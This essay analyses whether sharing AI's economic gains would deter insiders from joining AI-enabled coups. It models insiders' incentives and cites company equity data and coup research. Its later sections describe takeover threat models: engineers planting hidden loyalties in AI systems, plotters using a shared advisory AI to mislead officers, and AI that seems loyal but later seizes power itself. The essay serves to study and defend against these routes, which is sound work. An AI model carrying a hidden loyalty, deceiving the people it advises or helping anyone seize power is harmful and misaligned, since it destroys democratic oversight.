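The philosopher Will MacAskill (2025), in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, lists "promote credible benefit-sharing" among four ways to reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The other three are to restrict uses of AI that would assist a coup, to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to slow autocracies through export controls. He doesn't explain there how sharing would deter anyone.

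To prevent coups inside a country, his longer essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), recommends rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and oversight by several branches of government. He discusses benefit-sharing later, when he turns to relations between countries. He argues that other countries would feel less need to race to build AGI if the United States could credibly promise to share the gains from AI and respect their sovereignty. He thinks the promise would also serve American interests, because 80 percent of a very large pie is better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and a 20 percent chance of nothing.

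That reasoning suits a large country better than a person. If each doubling of a share adds the same satisfaction and a loser keeps a thousandth of the total, someone who already has 80 percent needs a 97 percent chance of winning to justify gambling for all of it. Someone who has 1 percent needs only a 33 percent chance, and nobody will offer an engineer or a colonel anything near 80 percent.

Much of the writing on AI-enabled coups recommends sharing AI capabilities or decision-making authority rather than income. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which MacAskill relies on, has sections on sharing access to AI capabilities and distributing decision-making authority, but none on sharing money. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends spreading powerful capabilities among many people and institutions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit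 Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) uses "benefit sharing" to mean sharing resources, access or profits, so two people who both favour it may want quite different things.

Plotters are less likely to win a coup if several companies, courts and government departments have AI as good as theirs. Sharing the income from AI changes what each insider stands to gain or lose, but not how strong the plotters are.

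In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) commits OpenAI to resisting the concentration of power and to universal prosperity, but he lists these as separate principles and does not argue that one would bring about the other. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a future in which power is broadly distributed as the safer one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and has warned that the gains could otherwise concentrate in a few firms like itself. OpenAI does not say in any of these statements that sharing the gains would make insiders refuse to join a seizure of power. That idea rests on MacAskill's half-sentence and an analogy with coups.

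### Who the insiders would be

At an AI company, engineers could secretly train a model to obey one person, and security staff could report this or ignore it. Some employees may also have access to "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. 80,000 Hours wants companies to restrict and monitor that access. In government, officials could hand over data, approve contracts or ignore a court order. Soldiers would either command the weapons the plotters needed or refuse to.

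These people earn very different amounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest AI company to study because it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Holders of its stock options, which let staff buy shares at a fixed low price, had paper gains of $119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. That is about $22 million per current employee, though the true average is lower because former employees hold some of the options.

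IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* notes that the filing doesn't show how the money is divided among individuals, so outside estimates vary. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees, not counting the founders, have at least $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million that is already theirs to keep. Early administrative staff also received options.

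A US army colonel's basic pay is roughly $150,000 a year, and a cabinet secretary earns about $250,000. A colonel would need about 150 years to earn $22 million. Plotters backed by an AI company could therefore offer a colonel or an official a reward the state could not match, whereas the company's own engineers may already have more money than they can spend.

Equity also affects an insider's decision differently from a salary. About $46 billion of Anthropic's $119 billion had not yet vested, so staff lose it if they leave too soon. An engineer who loses her job for refusing an improper instruction may also lose a fortune, so unvested equity can discourage refusal as well as crime. The value of the shares also depends on what happens to the company. If the company's own leaders tried to seize power and failed, the shares would probably collapse, and even an employee who had stayed out would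 lose most of her wealth. If they succeeded, her shares might soar. Once the attempt had begun, she would therefore have a financial reason to hope it worked, even if she had never wanted it. If instead a president tried to seize the company, the same shares would give her a reason to resist him.

We know little about how such people would behave under pressure. The best-known test of loyalty inside an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and the board gave way within days. The employees had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They were also loyal to Altman and reasonably feared that the company would fall apart. Once most colleagues had signed, holding out made little sense, as it does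 for the last regiment to join a winning coup. All of these motives favored signing, so the episode can't show which one mattered most.

A dispute at Google in 2018 is some evidence that well-paid engineers will object on principle. Thousands of employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. But refusing an order during a seizure of power could be much riskier than signing a letter alongside thousands of others.

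### What sharing does to the joining threshold

An insider's joining threshold depends on his income in four cases. If the coup fails, he gets s if he stayed out and f if he joined. If it succeeds, he gets n if he stayed out and w if he joined. The threshold rises with s/f, which measures his loss from joining a failed coup, and falls with w/n, which measures his gain from joining a successful one.

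Sharing the gains from AI raises s, and it raises n as well if the gains survive a takeover. AI growth also makes power more valuable, which raises w. The table uses the same invented starting point as before, and each doubling of income again adds the same amount of satisfaction.

| Case | s | w | n | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Shared gains double his income; prize unchanged | 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
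| Shared gains double his income; prize doubles too | 2 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Same, but the new ruler cuts off those who stayed out | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

Sharing the gains deters insiders well while the prize stays the same, but most of that effect disappears once the prize grows too. In the last row the threshold is slightly lower than where it began, so insiders would be slightly easier to recruit after a country doubled everyone's income than before.

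The prize could easily more than double. If the shared gains survive a takeover, the reward for joining can grow about three and a half times before the threshold falls back to 0.56. If they don't, a rise of about 70 percent is enough to bring it back to that level. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1 percent. Whoever controlled AI that did most of the world's work could far exceed both figures, though nobody knows how much of that income a plotter would pass on to a colonel.

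These thresholds assume that satisfaction keeps growing steadily with income. Some people think AI could make everyone so rich that nobody would risk prison for a second fortune. Suppose the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter, instead of a half, each time income doubles. The starting threshold is then 0.90, and it rises to 0.95 when income and prize both double. If the new ruler cuts off those who stayed out, it drops to 0.89. Insiders are much harder to tempt in every case, but the order of the cases stays the same, and whether sharing helps still depends on the promise that it will continue.

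Sharing may have a modest effect on whether a coup succeeds. When officers have slightly different private information, a coup succeeds if the share of insiders it needs is smaller than one minus their threshold. If sharing raises the threshold from 0.56 to 0.62, that limit falls from 44 to 38 percent of insiders. Sharing would therefore stop coups that need between 38 and 44 percent of insiders, but it would not stop a coup that needs 10 percent, which advanced AI might make possible.

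### Who pays for the sharing?

Broad sharing would also cost some insiders money, because the people who own AI companies would have to fund it. Suppose an engineer's income is 10 if she stays out of a coup that fails, 8 if she stays out of one that succeeds and 50 if she joins one that succeeds, with prison still at 0.1. She would join if the chance of success were above 0.72. If a new tax halved the first two incomes and the plotters promised to abolish it, that threshold would fall to 0.61.

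Hiroi and Omori find that major policy changes raise the risk of a coup in very unequal countries, which gives this worry some support. Software engineers can move abroad, so they may be more inclined to leave than to plot. Data centres and power stations are much harder to move, so their owners have more reason to fight.

Equal payments would also matter most to the lowest-paid insiders, such as soldiers, clerks and junior officials. An annual dividend of $10,000 would raise the income of a soldier on $50,000 by a fifth. For an engineer with $20 million invested at 4 percent, it would add a little over 1 percent. The larger gain for low-paid insiders is encouraging because Albrecht and Eibl found that social spending seemed to deter junior officers.

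### Would anyone keep the promise?

MacAskill asks for *credible* benefit-sharing. Credibility matters to the threshold because an insider will discount a promise that he doesn't expect the next ruler to honour, or that the present one hasn't yet kept.

Some critics think promises to share the gains from AI later are mainly a distraction from who is gathering power now. They argue that rulers have had to treat ordinary people well because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill those roles, they say, nobody with enough power to distribute the gains would have a reason to do so, and a ruler who began generously might come to question supporting people he no longer needed.

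The usual reply is Norway, which was already a prosperous democracy when it struck oil in 1969. It put much of the money into a public fund and did not become more authoritarian. If Norway could share a windfall for half a century, perhaps other countries can share the gains from AI.

Norway is a single, unusually favourable case. Its oil is offshore, and Nordvik did not find that offshore oil raises the risk of coups. Oil is also only about a fifth of the Norwegian economy in an ordinary year, and the state still depends on its citizens for almost everything else. Norway is evidence that a wealthy democracy can keep such a promise, but we can learn little from it about whether a democracy would do so if it no longer needed its people's work.

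How a country shares the gains also affects whether plotters can take them. If the president controls a national wealth fund, the fund becomes part of what plotters stand to gain, as foreign aid seems to. Shares held in people's own names are harder to confiscate quietly, and coups were rarer where property rights were secure. In a comment on MacAskill, one reader mentions a Foresight Institute proposal for national and regional funds that would hold shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. Several regional funds would presumably be harder to capture than one national fund.

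The coup evidence therefore supports the claim that it matters who can take the money. It gives much weaker support for spreading the money evenly, since studies of inequality and coups disagree. Higher average income goes with fewer coups, but in those data the incomes of insiders, bystanders and rulers usually rise together. The estimates therefore resemble the third row of the table and can't show what sharing alone would do. Nobody has measured an insider's threshold directly.

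### If the gains are safe, why resist?

Insiders whose income from AI is secure no matter who rules have less reason to join a coup, but also less reason to stop one.

Suppose an official learns of a plot and could lower its chance of success by 20 percentage points by reporting it. In the last row of the table, a successful coup would cut his income from 2 to 0.8, a loss of 0.92 in satisfaction, so reporting is worth 0.18 to him. If the gains mostly survive and his income falls only to 1.6, reporting is worth 0.04. If the new ruler would pay him in full, reporting is worth nothing, and even a small risk of losing his job would keep him quiet. This guarantee of full pay does the most to keep him from joining, since it gives him the highest joining threshold of the three cases, 0.65, but it also removes his financial reason to resist.

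People may also come to believe they would do well under a new ruler. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, argues that most people are basically good in good circumstances, and that someone with secure and absolute power over a loyal superintelligence would probably behave well. It puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1 to 10 percent. An insider who found this convincing, and who regarded a very bad outcome as no worse than prison, would expect that risk to reduce his satisfaction by 0.03 to 0.30, much less than he would lose if a new ruler cut him off. The essay is about which future would be best for humanity, so its effect on insiders is only an inference. People who win a struggle for absolute power are also unlikely to be typical, and an insider would have no way to hold the winner to his good intentions.

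When a coup needs many people, as Turkey's did in 2016, insiders' reluctance to join protects the government even if nobody is brave enough to resist. But in Thailand in 2006, the army commander already had the troops he needed. Comfortable insiders, who might do nothing to stop a seizure of power, would be a weakness in a case like that one, or in one where a company's leaders needed only their staff's silence.

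Insiders also resist for reasons other than money. The Korean officers who slowed the attack on parliament faced no obvious loss of income if martial law succeeded. Secure incomes would leave their legal and moral reasons intact, and may even make them easier to act on, since a person who can afford to lose a job can more easily refuse an order. But this is true only if the income doesn't depend on keeping the job, which favours a dividend over unvested shares.

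### People who want something other than money

Plotters often want power, status, safety from prosecution or the victory of a cause, which a dividend cannot provide. Yoon, for example, did not cite a larger income among his reasons for declaring martial law.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth but are keeping much more of their control. The seven co-founders hold nearly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offer price of $83 a share, each stake would be worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would leave each with about $4 billion. According to Mint's report on the company's filing to go public, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*, a company that the founders control is due to receive a single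 share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. He adds that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors.

Founders keep voting control at many technology companies, and nothing here suggests that these founders plan to seize power. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in the industry. People who are willing to give away most of a fortune are unlikely to be swayed toward or away from seizing power by the prospect of a larger one. Benefit-sharing would not deter anyone who did want to misuse voting control.

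A seizure of power also needs followers, and they may have more ordinary motives. Suppose one insider cares so much about the plotters' cause that its victory, if he takes part, is worth as much to him as a twentyfold rise in income. He would join at a 0.32 chance of success, while his less committed colleagues would need 0.56. Doubling everyone's income along with the prize raises his threshold to 0.38. His colleagues' threshold also rises by about six points, so he will still join at odds that they would refuse. How well sharing works therefore depends on how many insiders are committed to the cause. Companies that recruit people for their belief in a mission may have more committed people than an army does, although many of those beliefs are about preventing this kind of misuse.

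The coup evidence is only indirectly relevant. Singh and Orbach disagree about how much officers' beliefs matter, and no study compares how strongly income deters people with and without such beliefs.

### Fear of a rival

An insider may also join because he thinks somebody worse will take power if his side doesn't. In an AI race, that rival could be another company, a foreign government or a political opponent who would control the technology after the next election. The threat can also be personal, as it may have been for Niger's guard commander in 2023.

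Fear of a rival can make an insider more willing to join a coup. Take the insider whose income and prize have both doubled, with a threshold of 0.62. If he believes that there is an even chance a rival will take over and cut his income to 0.2 if the coup fails, keeping things as they are no longer looks safe, and his threshold drops to 0.50. Domestic benefit-sharing has little effect on this fear because he doesn't expect the rival to continue it.

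A credible promise from the rival would help much more. If the insider believed that the rival would leave him with 1.6, the same as a bystander gets under his own side's coup, his threshold would return to 0.61. This is the strongest argument for reading MacAskill's two proposals together, though he doesn't make it himself. International sharing is meant to reduce the need to race, and would-be strongmen have fewer excuses for emergency powers in a country that feels less threatened. Fewer engineers and officers would then believe that they had to choose between their own leader and a foreign one.

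But the promise would be hard to believe, because a country or company that gained a decisive lead in AI could break it with little consequence, and its rivals would know this before signing. Treaties with inspections, staged payments and assets held by a third party could help while each side can still punish the other. There is no example of such a promise surviving after one side had become unstoppable.

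### When growth leaves many people poorer

The case for sharing AI's benefits looks stronger when the alternative is growth that reaches only a few people. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Altman wrote in February 2025 that health and prosperity tend to improve with technology but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined". He has also suggested a "compute budget" that would give everyone some computing power to use AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025).

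In this case, an official's income might halve while the prize doubles. With s at 0.5, n at 0.4, w at 10 and f at 0.1, his threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.33, a much larger change than any in the first table. Benefit-sharing may help a country's stability most by preventing that fall, even if it couldn't make insiders much more reliable than they are today.

If AI replaces workers, their losses may be lasting even as the economy grows. That combination would also be worse than an ordinary slump because, in Kim's theory, a lasting slump shrinks the prize for seizing power, while here the prize would not shrink. National accounts would show a boom, as they showed growth in Ghana before its 1972 coup.

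The first people to lose out from AI might be young office workers, who command no troops. But their protests could persuade soldiers that the government would fall, and junior officers have relatives who need jobs.

Evidence from past slumps and droughts supports this link between hardship and coups, at least in poor farming countries. Nobody knows whether it would hold in a rich country with strong courts. The unemployed there would have savings and benefits, and could vote the government out. They might also vote for a leader who promised to take control of the AI companies on their behalf. Rich democracies have so far been more vulnerable to elected leaders who gather too much power than to military coups.

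## What if AI makes the insiders unnecessary?

Shared prosperity can deter a coup by making soldiers and officials reluctant to join, but only if plotters need them. Coups so far have needed soldiers to occupy buildings, commanders to keep other units in their barracks and officials to run the state afterwards. If AI could do that work, plotters could act without them.

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could make the insiders unnecessary. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, it points out, and this spreads power through society. Any of these people can refuse an order or carry it out slowly, as some South Korean officers did in 2024. An AI system might obey one person without hesitation. If machines under Yoon's sole command had surrounded the Assembly, whether they broke down the door would have depended on decisions their designers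 had made months earlier.

The AI they describe is far more capable than anything available when they wrote in April 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and it would control robots that could do a soldier's job. They expect automation to be gradual, but they think even a partly automated army would be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. 80,000 Hours also thinks a small group could seize power this way without help from other people.

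Ordinary people would lose influence too. A strike hurts a ruler because he needs the strikers' work, and a large protest can persuade officers that the government will fall. Davidson and colleagues think a new ruler could replace strikers with AI. Protests would also lose this effect on an automated army, because machines would not need to judge from the size of a crowd what other machines will do. Since the public's income seems to affect coups mostly through soldiers, sharing the gains from AI with the public would do less to deter a coup in a country with an automated army.

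### Who would still have to cooperate

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes by which AI could help a small group take power. Each still needs some people at first.

| Route | People whose help or silence plotters need at first | People they could later do without |
|---|---|---|
| A leader fills an institution with AI that openly obeys him | Officials who approve and buy the systems, engineers who build them, courts that allow it | The soldiers or civil servants whom the systems replace |
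| Someone gives AI a hidden loyalty before others start using it | Engineers who would do the work or notice it, auditors who check the systems | The engineers |
| A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves | Colleagues and officials who accept the restriction | Researchers, advisers and other staff |

On the first route, the people who matter would be making fairly ordinary decisions, such as how quickly to modernise the army and whose orders its robots should follow. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, while threats from a rival power create pressure to deploy them quickly. Nobody asks the officials to join a coup, and the head of state may not be planning one. The joining threshold describes someone weighing a coup's chances, so it doesn't apply to an official approving a contract, and a higher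 income would give her no reason to object.

Engineers on the second route are much more like officers in a coup. In 2025, hiding a loyalty in a major AI system took a great deal of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. An executive who wanted this would have had to recruit some of the engineers, so their thresholds would have mattered. If AI did the research, the executive could instruct the AI instead of recruiting engineers.

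On the third route, leaders can justify restricting access on security grounds, and they may be right. Staff who object would have to argue against a sensible precaution without knowing what the leaders intend.

Plotters could also use AI to win officers over instead of replacing them. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers take advice from the same AI system, and plotters who control it use it to tell them all that the coup has broad support. This would let them do what Singh calls "making a fact" without a radio station. An officer with a threshold of 0.72 would still join if the AI convinced him that the coup had a 0.9 chance of success. Buying AI from several suppliers would make this harder, because officers could compare the advice they got from different systems.

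### Why the reward for joining may not last

Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup leader could later replace even his closest allies with AI. They present this as a danger to society, but it should also worry the allies. A general who helps a coup today can expect some of his reward to last, because the new ruler needs someone to run the army. If AI can run the army, the ruler needs the general only until the coup is over.

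Rulers have always purged allies, but until now they have had to replace them with other people, who also wanted to be paid. This gave allies as a group some protection, even if it didn't save every individual.

The risk of replacement lowers w, the reward for joining a successful coup, in the joining threshold. If the insider whose ordinary income and potential reward have both doubled because of AI stays out, his income is 2 if the coup fails and 1.6 if it succeeds. If he joins, his income is 0.1 if the coup fails and 10 if it succeeds.

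| What he expects after joining a successful coup | Threshold |
|---|---|
| He keeps the full reward | 0.62 |
| Even chance that the ruler later cuts him to a bystander's income | 0.77 |
| Even chance that the ruler later cuts him to a quarter of a bystander's income | 0.93 |
| The ruler will certainly cut him to a bystander's income | 1.00 |

The third row may be realistic, because a former conspirator knows how the ruler took power and has shown he is willing to break the law. In the last row, he gains nothing by joining and would do so only if he were sure of success.

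This deterrent doesn't depend on how a country shares the gains from AI. Without any sharing, an even chance of falling to a bystander's income raises the insider's threshold from 0.56 to 0.72. Doubling his ordinary income had the same effect when the prize didn't change.

A ruler who no longer needed people might not spare bystanders either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he eventually cuts everyone's income to 0.2, whether or not they joined. The threshold is still 0.77, because the cut would affect joiners and bystanders alike. But an official who could reduce the coup's chance of success by 20 percentage points would gain 0.25 in satisfaction by reporting it, compared with 0.04 if the official expected to keep an income of 1.6. Unlike a secure income, fear of replacement gives insiders a reason to resist a coup as well as a reason not to join it.

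Plotters could try to reassure their recruits by paying them in advance, though a ruler with total control might take the money back. They could also argue that in a very rich country, keeping a few hundred allies in luxury would cost almost nothing. That may be true, but treating bystanders well would also cost little, so recruits would have less to gain by joining. 80,000 Hours makes a related point, that a ruler whose power was completely secure would have fewer rational reasons for repression.

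A more promising answer is to build AI systems that act only when several conspirators agree, so the leader can't discard any of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend joint approval for military AI as a safeguard against coups, and plotters could use the same rule to protect one another. But each would have to trust that the system had no hidden loyalty to the leader. An engineer might be able to check this, but a colonel would have to rely on someone else's assurance.

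There is no direct evidence on whether insiders would think this far ahead. Engineers who spend their days automating their own work probably would, though officers with a few hours to choose a side may not.

### What armoured vehicles did to coup risk

No army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines, so the nearest evidence comes from machines that make each soldier more powerful. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, measured how many armoured vehicles countries had per 100 ground troops between 1979 and 2019. Their data cover 6,153 country-years, 155 of which had at least one coup attempt.

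In theory, tanks could make coups either more or less common. They help plotters seize buildings and frighten off opponents. But new equipment may also keep officers content, and tanks make a coup that goes wrong much bloodier.

Coup attempts were less common in more mechanized armies. The predicted yearly risk of an attempt was 3.5 percent for an army with no armoured vehicles and 1.8 percent for one with about three per 100 troops, a higher ratio than in three-quarters of the armies in the data. For the most mechanized armies, it was about 0.6 percent. Mechanization made no difference to whether attempts succeeded.

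Choulis and colleagues explain this as a coordination problem. Plotters have to work in secret, so they can't be sure how many units will support them. If they guess wrong, a clash between armoured units kills more soldiers and destroys more of the army than one between riflemen. Tanks are also hard to hide and usually have to travel from bases outside the capital. In Turkey in 2016, civilians blocked the gates of some bases before the tanks could leave. Senior officers also know roughly which units have the vehicles, so a weak faction has more trouble convincing them that it has already won.

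The results held when the researchers controlled for military spending, which suggests that mechanization isn't only a sign of a well-funded army. The model is also another test of whether prosperity prevents coups. Income per head had no clear effect, while a seven-point drop in growth raised the odds of an attempt by a little over a fifth. Gläßel and colleagues found almost exactly the same in countries fighting insurgencies.

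The evidence on mechanization has weaknesses. An army's stock of vehicles changes slowly, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing countries rather than following one country over time, and heavily mechanized countries may differ in ways that the controls miss. Mechanization also does little to help predict coups. When Choulis and colleagues tested their model on data it had not seen, it had about an 82 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen coup year as riskier than a randomly chosen year without a coup. Leaving out mechanization lowered this by only half a percentage point on average, and in three of ten tests the model did better without it.

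The larger problem is that the study covers weapons with crews, such as tanks. If Choulis and colleagues are right, mechanization deters officers from attempting coups because they fear a battle in which soldiers from the same army kill one another. Weapons without crews would remove much of that fear, since plotters might lose mainly equipment if a coup failed. The study is a reason to doubt that powerful weapons make coups more likely when many people operate them, but we can learn much less from it about weapons that are all controlled by one person.

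### How much human work is left

Davidson and colleagues expect competition to push AI companies into automating their own work. When they wrote, many researchers needed access to powerful models to do their jobs. Once AI can do the research, companies could replace these researchers, and perhaps only senior leaders would keep access to the best systems.

Giving some tasks to AI doesn't by itself remove the people who used to do them. An engineer who supervises an AI system can still notice and report something improper, although she may notice less if she supervises much more work.

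Armed forces seem to be further from replacing people. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers designed military AI only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. Russia and Ukraine have both used enormous numbers of drones, but each still needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Replacing infantry with robots would require major technical advances. Cost may not be an obstacle for long. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour after mass production.

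If AI takes over research before it takes over fighting, engineers at AI companies will lose their bargaining power before soldiers do. A mass threat to resign, like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI, would be much less effective at a company whose AI could continue the research without them.

### How the deterrent would fade

The need for insiders could shrink gradually. Suppose a country has 100 key posts, and a coup succeeds if its supporters hold 50 of them. Without AI, plotters need half the people in these posts. If AI that obeys the plotters holds 20 posts, they need 30 of the remaining 80 people, or 37.5 percent. If it holds 40, they need 10 of the remaining 60, or about 17 percent, and if it holds 50, they need no human supporters in these posts.

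Under the earlier rule, the coup succeeds once the share of insiders it needs falls below one minus their threshold, so we can calculate how much loyal AI it takes to overcome each threshold.

| Insiders' situation | Threshold | Posts held by loyal AI at which the coup starts to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI gains | 0.56 | About 10 |
| Income and reward for joining both double | 0.62 | About 19 |
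| Income doubles, reward stays the same | 0.72 | About 31 |
| Income and reward both double, but joiners fear replacement | 0.77 | About 35 |

Sharing the gains from AI delays the danger in this example, because plotters need about twice as many loyal machines when both income and the reward double. But even insiders who would never join can't stop the coup once loyal AI holds 50 posts. The example treats all posts as equally important. In reality some matter more, so a president who automated only the units around the capital could reach the danger point much sooner.

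Plotters who need fewer people can also offer each of them more. A reward fund of $10 billion would give 10,000 insiders $1 million each, or 100 insiders $100 million each. In the formula, raising the reward for joining from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold from 0.62 to 0.42. If recruits think there is a 50% chance that the ruler will later cut them to a bystander's income, the same increase lowers it only to 0.59. Fear of being replaced could cancel most of the effect of a much larger reward.

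All of this assumes that the AI obeys the plotters. If AI held 20 of the 100 posts and refused to take part in any coup, plotters would need 50 of the remaining 80 people, or 62.5 percent, and a threshold of only 0.38 would stop them. If AI that refused held more than half the posts, the coup couldn't succeed. How AI systems respond to orders to help with a coup could therefore matter more than what insiders earn.

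### Why the need for people may last

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay widely distributed. AI may prove less capable than its developers expect at what would matter most, such as persuasion. Automated research may speed up progress only slightly, in which case no company would get far ahead, and rival companies could help block a seizure of power. Voters, journalists and politicians also stand to lose power, and would resist if they could see what was happening.

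Plotters may also be unable to trust their own AI systems. If they stake their lives on an AI army, they must be confident that it will obey them and won't turn on them, and today's methods can't guarantee that. An unreliable AI system would restrain them much as an unreliable colonel would, but only if they could see that it was unreliable. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters might use AI that seemed loyal but was not, and that the coup could succeed before the AI took power for itself.

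It is very uncertain when AI could make insiders unnecessary. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116. Several AI company leaders expect human-level AI within a few years. Neither survey date shows when insiders will stop mattering, because a plotter doesn't need to automate every job in the economy.

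Governments could also choose to keep people necessary after the technology no longer needs them. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving junior officers control of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need human subordinates to use a large force. They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any domestic uprising. They want AI company employees to keep some influence over development even after AI can replace them.

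With such rules, an insider's income, conscience and expectations could still affect the outcome. The rules would add expense and delay, and a leader who wanted absolute power would have an obvious reason to remove them. But he would have to remove them while he still needed the cooperation of the people whose role they protect.
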